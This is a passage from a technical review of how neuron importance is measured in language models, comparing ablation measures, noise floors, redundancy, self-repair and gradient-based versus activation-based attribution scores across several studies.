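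KL divergence compares the whole output distribution after ablation with the original one. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether a neuron helps or harms. The loss can show this, but it is noisier because it uses only the one token that came next in the text. Li and Janson prefer KL divergence partly for this reason. They also note that a component that adds noise to the predictions without making them better or worse on average would matter by KL divergence but not by loss.

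Accuracy changes only when the top prediction changes, so it is a poor measure for single neurons. For larger interventions, it may show damage that the loss does not show. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed attention heads from four small models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The paper compared two rankings of the heads, one based on the loss on the final answer and the other on the loss on the reasoning. The reasoning usually states the answer, so the model can copy it, and the loss on the answer is at most 0.0036. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, pruning by the answer-based ranking lowered accuracy by 27.6 and 32.2 points more than pruning by the reasoning-based ranking.

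In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ablating neurons by the answer-based ranking lowered accuracy by 20.5 more points but gave a reasoning loss 0.35 lower. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy difference runs from −7.4 to 38.4, so this is weak evidence that a ranking can lower accuracy more and still give a lower reasoning loss.

### The measurement floor

The same paper gives the strongest reason to doubt single-neuron ablation. Mishra studied the 250,880 MLP neurons of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, measuring how ablation changed the model's average loss on written reasoning about grade-school math problems. A sham change about the size of a rounding error set the measurement floor at 0.0001. The median effect of ablating a single neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of that floor.

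Mishra then split the reasoning texts in half, ranked the neurons on each half, and compared the rankings. The other rows show the same comparison for groups of neurons ablated together.

| Neurons per group | Rank correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

The ranking of single neurons is close to random. For groups larger than 100, the correlation stays above 0.8.

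Adding up single-neuron effects doesn't predict group effects either. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, ablating the whole group raised the loss 90% of the time, but the members' separate effects summed to a decrease in every group. The group effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

Mishra's conclusion that individual effects cancel is an incomplete explanation, because a signed sum already includes any cancellation between positive and negative effects. The disagreement between the summed effects and the group measurement could also come from real interactions between neurons, or from a small error shared by all the single-neuron measurements. An error of −0.00002 per neuron would add up to −0.002 over 100 neurons, but would enter the group measurement only once. According to its limitations section, the paper also estimates neuron effects with a gradient approximation whose rank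 correlation with true ablation is only 0.65, which could account for some of the disagreement.

Noise in the measured ablation effects limits how well any score can appear to predict them. If the measurements have reliability r (the correlation expected between two repeats of the whole measurement), even a score that matched the true effects perfectly would correlate with the measured ones at only about √r. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates r as 2h/(1 + h), where h is the correlation between two halves of the measurements. This puts the highest expected correlation at about 0.33 for single neurons and 0.94 for groups of 100. These figures are rough because the formulas assume independent errors and ordinary rather than rank correlations.

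A low correlation with single-neuron ablation is therefore weak evidence against a score. A correlation can still exceed the ceiling, as the 0.65 does, because the two halves differ in content as well as in random error, and a score computed on the same tokens as the ablation can correctly predict effects specific to those tokens. Such a correlation shows that the score approximates ablation on that text, but not that the ranking would hold on new text. A sample with extra neurons from the top of the ranking also tends to give a higher correlation than a random sample, because strong effects are easier to distinguish from noise.

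The floor applies to one model and one outcome. The model ran in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, and higher precision would probably lower the floor. Some neurons have effects well above it, such as the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues measured individually in GPT-2. A ranking that is unreliable for most neurons can still identify an important set. When Mishra ablated the top 1% of neurons together, the loss rose by 0.70. Ablating random groups, including some ten times as large, raised it by at most 0.085.

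### Six neurons that back each other up

Shilov and colleagues found a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B for words after "an", and its large effect seems to contradict these tiny ones. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 on 8,000 randomly chosen prompts ending in "an". The probability of the model's top token averaged 0.57 before zeroing and changed by 0.42 on average. Zeroing six random neurons did almost nothing.

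They then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group had already passed their earlier tests. Throughout, they also zeroed the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except the four that often rank in their layer's top five.

| Neurons removed from the group | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
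| All except the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the group's effect alone, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. Ablating one neuron at a time would rank all six near the bottom, even on prompts where the group is decisive.

Averaging explains most of the remaining gap between the two studies. Suppose one token in 1,000 follows "an", and removing the group has no effect on other tokens. A change of 5 on those tokens averages to 0.005 over the whole text, which is still 50 times Mishra's floor. A change of 0.01, about the most that removing one neuron caused, averages to 0.00001, a tenth of the floor. KL divergence and loss are different measures, but averaging dilutes both in the same way. A neuron with a narrow function therefore needs testing on text where that function matters, together with any neurons that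 duplicate it.

Not every group has this redundancy. In a group of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Ablating larger groups can also have domain-specific effects. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons selected on language tasks in six models. Performance fell by 20.4% on other language tasks but changed by less than 0.5% in other domains.

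### Self-repair

The "an" neurons can replace each other because several of them already do the same job. In self-repair, later parts of the model change what they do when an earlier part is missing.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared what each layer adds directly to the top token's logit with how much that logit drops after resample ablation. They used a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. For most layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be larger because ablation also disrupts later layers. In one example, ablating layer 18's attention made layer 20's attention contribute more. Late MLPs, which often reduce the top token's logit, also reduced it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

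In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same for individual attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

Part of the repair comes from the final layer normalization. With S and S′ as the divisors before and after ablation,

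change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

This is the earlier formula for removing a whole contribution, applied to a head. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, whereas it would change by −0.5 if the divisor stayed fixed. The 2% change in the divisor therefore repairs 0.19 without any other component responding.

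Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head contributed most, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest either freezing the norm or avoiding zero ablation. But freezing the norm would hide the effect of entropy neurons, which work through the divisor.

They attribute about 30% to LayerNorm, describing this both as a share of the self-repair and as a share of the head's direct effect, but their calculation gives the share of the direct effect. If a model repairs 60% of a head's direct effect and LayerNorm accounts for 30% of that direct effect, then LayerNorm accounts for half of the repair. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they treat the result as a rough indication.

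Individual neurons account for some of the remaining compensation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes the subtraction too, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested. The neurons that compensate differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of tokens.

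This kind of opposition exists even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighboring layers in Llama 3.1 8B partly reverse each other's output in normal use, with an average cosine of about −0.2. MLPs do most of the reversing. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent repair reflects an opposition already present in the intact model. An ordinary gradient includes this response, so if the response is proportional, gradient × activation would also give 0.3 in the example above, while a score that counts only direct effects would give 1.

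Other components do compensate for the damage, though. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Components outside the ablated heads and the known opposing heads supplied 0.51 of it by contributing more than before. A gradient taken in the intact model can miss compensation that occurs only when the damage is large.

Backups also rank low when a researcher ablates components one at a time. In GPT-2 Small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed three attention heads that name the recipient of an object, and the model's margin for the right name fell by 0.28. Removing eight known backup heads instead lowered it by 0.30, but removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of removing each head alone. Ye found a similar pattern in toy models, where removing the overrated components together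 did about 14 times as much damage as removing one on average.

Interactions can also make components' separate effects sum to more than their joint effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) ablated pairs of early MLPs in GPT-2 Small. In four of the six pairs, each MLP mattered less once the other was ablated, as expected if one supplies the other's input, and in the other two, each mattered more. The interaction had the same sign under mean and resample ablation in every pair, so these interactions don't seem to depend on the replacement value.

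*Conditional Co-Ablation* finds backup heads by ablating the primary heads first and measuring how much each remaining head's effect grows. Researchers could do the same with neurons, but testing every pair in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 105 billion forward passes per prompt. They would have to start from a short list chosen by a score that takes less compute to calculate.

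## Which scores best predict the effect of ablation

Shilov and colleagues ran the largest comparison of scores for making such a short list. They repeated their search for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with eight scores, keeping the top five neurons in each layer at the last token of a prompt. They then linked neurons that appeared on the same lists far more often than would be expected from their separate frequencies, split the resulting network into groups of 2 to 128 neurons, and tested the groups by ablation on 852,263 prompts.

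A group of neurons explains a prompt if it passes three tests in the same set of layers. Zeroing the group must change the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers must also change it by at least 0.7, which shows that the layers matter on that prompt. Zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers except the group must change it by no more than 0.2. The last two tests leave intact a few neurons that rank in the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

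The table gives the share of prompts explained by at least one of the first 10,000 groups, added in order of how many new prompts each explains.

| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation, log probability of the top token | 9.94% |
| Gradient × standardized activation | 9.04% |
| Gradient × activation, log probability of the next token in the text | 8.88% |
| Gradient × activation, margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
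| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Output norm | 2.74% |
| Raw activation | 2.72% |
| Standardized activation alone | 2.53% |

Including the gradient in a score increases coverage the most. Multiplying raw activation by the gradient raises coverage from 2.72% to 9.94%, and the gradient alone covers more than twice as many prompts as any score without it. Weighting activation by the length of the output vector adds only 0.02 percentage points, or about 170 prompts.

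Shilov and colleagues made the shuffled groups by taking the groups found with gradient × activation and swapping neurons between them within each layer. The shuffled groups contain well-chosen neurons in the wrong combinations, yet they cover slightly more prompts than groups of highly active neurons in their original combinations. Some of this coverage is luck, since with 10,000 groups some are likely to pass by chance. The best ten shuffled groups cover less than 0.2% of prompts.

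Steady neurons, which are strongly active on every prompt, can't be the main reason raw activation does so badly. Each one takes one of the five places in its layer every time but never joins a group, because it appears with every other neuron exactly as often as chance predicts. Yet standardizing removes these neurons from the lists, and coverage still fell slightly. The comparison is a little unfair to standardized activation, which measures distance from the mean, while the tests set neurons to zero.

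### What the comparison leaves open

Each list ranks neurons within one layer on one token, so dividing the scores by the length of the layer's output or of the residual stream would leave every list unchanged. The output-norm ratio would therefore also have covered 2.74% of prompts. Ranking within one layer also means the experiment doesn't test rankings across layers, where Ye found that a gradient score favored early layers in toy models.

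Coverage also differs from correlation with single-neuron ablation. A neuron in the group for words after "an" can help explain thousands of prompts, even though removing it alone has almost no effect.

Gradient × activation has a built-in advantage because it uses the top token's log probability, and the tests measure how much ablation disturbs that same prediction. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict such disturbances, but it doesn't show that the score would also be best for preserving a layer's whole output. Shilov and colleagues also chose the grouping settings for their main experiment based on coverage with gradient × activation, which may have helped that score somewhat.

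Shilov and colleagues separately checked whether gradient × activation finds neurons that an earlier study had linked to addition. Feucht and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, had found these neurons in layer 18 of the same model. They learned which directions in the layer's output carry the answer, then selected neurons whose output vectors align with those directions. Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's 14,336 neurons by average gradient × activation on 256 prompts each for adding numbers, hours, months and weekdays. The top 40 for each kind of addition included 17 of the 28 known neurons for numbers, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. A random 40 would include less than one on average in each case. The check shows that gradient × activation finds relevant neurons, but it doesn't compare it with other scores.

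### Keeping a circuit and removing it

Some gradient methods rank neurons better than others. Arora and colleagues compared RelP, which simplifies several nonlinear steps in the backward pass, with integrated gradients on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with the first noun. They scored neurons on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, then tested each method's top-ranked neurons on 40 new pairs. The target m was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.

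They measured how much of the target a circuit preserves on its own:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

Here "nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average activation. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula after setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaving the others unchanged. A lower completeness score is better, despite the name. For example, suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 when every neuron is set to its average. If m is 3.8 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the rest of the model intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95 and its completeness is 0.05.

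Both measures are needed because many neurons have backups. A list that leaves out the backups can be perfectly faithful, but the model will still perform the task when a researcher removes the listed neurons.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures. Integrated gradients needed more neurons and ten backward passes instead of one. RelP also did better when Arora and colleagues computed the scores without counterfactual sentences. In the much smaller Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP gave more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients. Both comparisons leave out raw activation and output norms, so they help in choosing between gradient methods but don't show whether a gradient is necessary.

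Arora and colleagues also ranked the connections between the top 1,000 neurons. Counting only a neuron's direct effect on another neuron gave more faithful circuits than counting effects through the MLPs between them. About 100,000 connections were enough for faithfulness above 80%.

The researchers used RelP on the instruction-tuned version of the model, with questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. The researchers sorted 23 of these, chosen for their especially clear descriptions, into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups.

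One neuron in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. Changing its activation alone could switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This is strong evidence that some highly ranked neurons have large individual effects. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly by their descriptions and didn't steer low-ranked neurons for comparison, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the ranking as a whole.

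### Correlations with activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared gradient estimates with measured effects on 100 pairs of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to name the person who receives an object, and the second prompt in each pair swaps the two people's names. The researchers measured the true effects by activation patching from the second prompt into the first. The table shows the Pearson correlation between these effects and each of two estimates for the outputs of whole MLPs, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

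| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |

RelP did better in all eight models, averaging 0.93 against 0.48 for attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients. RelP was least accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight, so its near-perfect results in small models may not hold for larger ones.

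These correlations probably understate how well ordinary gradients work for single neurons. Patching a whole MLP changes thousands of neurons at once, and first-order estimates are less reliable for large changes. Pearson correlations also depend heavily on extreme values, so a bad estimate for one MLP can greatly lower the correlation for a whole model. In GPT-2 Small, the first MLP works almost as an extension of the token embedding, and attribution patching was notably unreliable for that MLP. The most comparable figure for single neurons is Mishra's rank correlation of 0.65 between a gradient approximation and true ablation, in a different model.

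Ordinary gradients were accurate for attention outputs, with correlations of about 0.88 or higher in six of the eight models. In GPT-2 Small, gradients slightly outperformed RelP (0.979 against 0.962). RelP's large gains over gradients were for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

Freezing the norm may not be the main source of those gains. For GPT-2 and Pythia, this version of RelP froze only the divisor in layer normalization and part of the nonlinearity in the MLP. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small did not make attribution patching more accurate in the residual stream. Freezing the nonlinearity may therefore have contributed more, but nobody has tested the two changes separately in this experiment.

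### A benchmark that includes a target-free score

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that find circuits. Besides gradient methods, it includes information flow routes, which scores a connection between two components highly when the vector one writes is similar to the vector the other reads. Like the output-norm ratio, this method compares a contribution with another vector and needs no target, but it also takes direction into account.

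For each method, Mueller and colleagues built circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections. They replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from counterfactual prompts and measured the average distance of the faithfulness from 1 over the range of sizes. The middle column below averages this distance over 11 combinations of model and task, and lower is better. The last column gives the AUROC for telling a known circuit's connections from the others in a small model that they trained to contain that circuit. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

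| Method | Average distance from the full model | Finding the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (moving the inputs), connections | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, single coordinates | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Attribution patching, single coordinates | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes, connections | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Random scores, connections | 0.72 | 0.44 |

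Attribution patching on connections outperformed information flow routes in all 11 combinations. Information flow routes, which doesn't use a target, beat random scores in eight of them, sometimes narrowly, and did worse than random in the other three. It found the known circuit about as well as the gradient methods did, so similarity between vectors does contain some useful information.

The rows for single coordinates are less relevant to MLP neurons than they appear, because what Mueller and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of the outputs of whole MLPs and attention heads, after the down-projection. Selecting one coordinate counts as selecting a share of all its outgoing connections, which makes such circuits look large. The overall measure also gives little weight to the top of a ranking, because circuits with more than 10% of the connections make up nine-tenths of the range of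 sizes.

More surprisingly, on two of the benchmark's tasks in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, scores from actually patching each connection did worse than gradient estimates of the same effects. Patching gave distances of 0.49 and 0.36, while the estimates gave 0.15 and 0.07. Patching was also worse than random at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because patching is so slow that they used fewer examples, and because it changes connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of changing many together.

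A score could therefore predict the effects of ablating single neurons less accurately than another score and still select a better circuit. So a high correlation with those effects is an incomplete test of a score, especially when some neurons can compensate for the loss of others.

### Removing the top ten neurons

Some years earlier, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) had compared simpler scores in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. They used questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colors, numbers or months. For each of 1,350 questions in GPT-2 large and 3,141 in Llama-7B, they zeroed the ten MLP neurons with the highest scores in the whole model. If a score is good, zeroing the neurons it ranks highest should make the correct answer much less likely.

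| Score used to choose the ten neurons | Probability of the answer, GPT-2 large | Probability of the answer, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Activation divided by the answer's rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Answer's rank alone | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the output vector alone | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Output norm | 8.1% | 22.6% |
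| Raw activation | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Yu and Ananiadou proposed the increase in log probability as a score. It measures how much the answer's log probability rises when one neuron's contribution is added to the residual stream just before the MLP, with the stream converted into token probabilities before and after the addition. The "rank" rows apply the same kind of conversion to the neuron's output vector alone and give the answer's position in the resulting list of tokens.

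Removing the neurons that a score ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 0.2 points only when the score used both the direction of the output vector and the correct answer. Removing the ten most active neurons made the correct answer slightly more likely, as did removing the ten with the largest output norms. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that the length of the output vector is unimportant for attribution, and suggest that the most active neurons may promote competing answers.

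Those neurons may still have large effects on individual questions. In Llama-7B, removing the most active ones raised the average probability of the answer but lowered its average log probability from −2.24 to −2.35, so the answer must have become more likely on some questions and less likely on others. An absolute measure such as KL divergence would have counted changes in both directions.

The test also puts activation and output norms at a disadvantage because it compares them across layers, whose scales differ. Even among scores with a target, the choice between probability and log probability affects which layers rank highest. In Llama-7B, the increase in log probability selected neurons from layers 17 to 31, while the increase in probability selected them mostly from layers 23 to 31. Yu and Ananiadou didn't test gradient scores, so their results support using a target and a direction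 but don't show that a derivative is the best way to do so.

Kavuri and colleagues later tested many of the same scores in GPT-2 large. They removed the top ten neurons under each score and measured how well the model predicted the last token of ten hateful sentences.

| Score used to choose the ten neurons | Average probability | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Their own score | 0.000005 | −12.20 |
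| Increase in log probability | 0.100 | −10.88 |
| Raw activation | 0.007 | −5.23 |
| Output norm | 0.396 | −1.14 |
| Length of the output vector alone | 0.987 | −0.01 |

Here, removing the neurons chosen by raw activation did far more damage than removing those chosen by output norm, whereas in Yu and Ananiadou's test neither did any damage on average. The models and the number of neurons were the same, so the difference probably comes from the text or the implementation. With only ten sentences, a single sentence can also change the result. The increase in log probability looks like a worse score than raw activation when damage is measured by average probability, but a much better one when it is measured by average log probability. This would be expected if removing the neurons it selected ruined nine predictions and left the tenth intact.

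Kavuri and colleagues' own score starts from an average representation of 2,000 hateful comments and measures how much deleting each neuron changes the log probabilities of a list of hate-related words. Removing the ten neurons it selects seems to have broken GPT-2's predictions altogether. The average log probability was −12.20, which is worse than the −10.82 from guessing uniformly among the model's 50,257 tokens. This damage looks too general to support their conclusion that the neurons are strongly associated with hate speech, and the experiment has no ordinary text as a control.

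The effect was more specific in their test on gender. Removing the top neuron for male stereotypes lowered accuracy on biographies of men from 98.4% to 69.2% but raised accuracy on biographies of women from 95.1% to 98.6%.

So far, multiplying by the length of the output vector has not improved predictions of what happens when neurons are switched off. It made almost no difference in Llama-3.1-8B, did not help in Yu and Ananiadou's tests, and made the results worse on Kavuri and colleagues' ten sentences.

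### When length is the right measure

The output norm is better suited to preserving a layer's whole output. If a researcher deletes a set of neurons, the squared error in the output is

‖sum of aᵢwᵢ‖² = sum of aᵢ²‖wᵢ‖² + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢaⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)

where the sums run over the deleted neurons. If their contributions are nearly perpendicular, the last sum is close to zero. Deleting the neurons with the smallest output norms then gives the smallest error for a given number of deletions. The effect on one prediction is instead approximately the sum of aᵢ(wᵢ · g), where g is the gradient of the target with respect to the stream.

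Suppose a layer has three neurons and the target is the first coordinate of its output:

| Neuron | Contribution | Output norm | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | (0.5, 6) | 6.02 | 0.5 |
| K | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| L | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |

The full output is (2.5, 9), with length 9.34. A researcher who can keep only two neurons gets different results from the two scores:

| Score | Neurons kept | Error in the output | Target |
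|---|---|---|---|
| Output norm | J and L | 2, or 21% | 0.5 |
| Gradient × activation | J and K | 3, or 32% | 2.5 |

Gradient × activation preserves the target completely, while the output norm loses 80% of it but leaves a smaller error in the layer's output.

There is also a way to justify the output norm in terms of predictions. Suppose g has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any direction in a stream with d coordinates. The average squared effect of a contribution c is then

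average of (c · g)² = ‖c‖² / d

so ranking by length is the same as ranking by typical effect over all possible targets. A real model doesn't use all directions equally. Entropy neurons, for example, write in directions that barely affect any individual logit. But when the target is unknown, length is a reasonable default.

This helps explain why Tigges and colleagues could delete the weakest neuron activations with little increase in loss, even though strong activation is a poor guide to which neurons drive a particular answer. A weak activation usually makes a contribution too short to do much in any direction, while a strong activation makes a long one that may or may not point in a direction that matters for the answer.

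Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, tested the two factors separately with a different target: the input that a later neuron receives just before its nonlinearity. If the later neuron has input weights v and the norm's divisor is r, an earlier neuron adds (a/r)(v · w) to that input. Their score is the variance of this amount over a sample of text:

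score = (v · w)² × variance of a/r

The first factor serves as the gradient and measures alignment, or how strongly the later neuron reads what the earlier one writes. The second measures how much the earlier neuron's activation varies. If we hold the divisor fixed and count only the direct path between the neurons, the product of the two factors exactly equals the average squared effect of mean ablation.

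For each later neuron, Knittel and Pfister kept a small share of the earlier neurons and attention outputs and replaced the direct contributions of the rest with their averages. They then measured how well the altered input still distinguished the tokens on which the later neuron was active. They ran this test on four sizes of GPT-2 and on Qwen2.5-0.5B. With the full score, keeping 5% of the earlier components gave an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers.

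Alignment alone did nearly as well as the full score in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Large and XL, but adding the variance clearly helped in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Variance alone was much worse than the full score in every model. This agrees with the results in Llama-3.1-8B, where the gradient alone beat activation alone and their product did best. However, the variance factor leaves out the length of the output vector, so the experiment doesn't test the output norm.

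They also applied the selections in every layer at once and measured the model's perplexity. Choosing different inputs for each later neuron gave lower perplexity than keeping the same high-variance components for all of them, but the advantage shrank as they kept fewer components. It started shrinking between 10% and 5% of components in GPT-2 Small and Medium, around 15% in GPT-2 Large and XL, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

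Permanently deleting a neuron removes its output for every later neuron, so the decision requires a single score that covers them all. Summing Knittel and Pfister's score over the later neurons would give one. If the later neurons' input weights pointed evenly in all directions and the divisor stayed constant, this sum would be proportional to ‖w‖² times the variance of a, which is the average squared norm of the neuron's output after subtracting its mean. In the experiment, later neurons depended disproportionately on the layers just before them, which suggests that real connections are less even.
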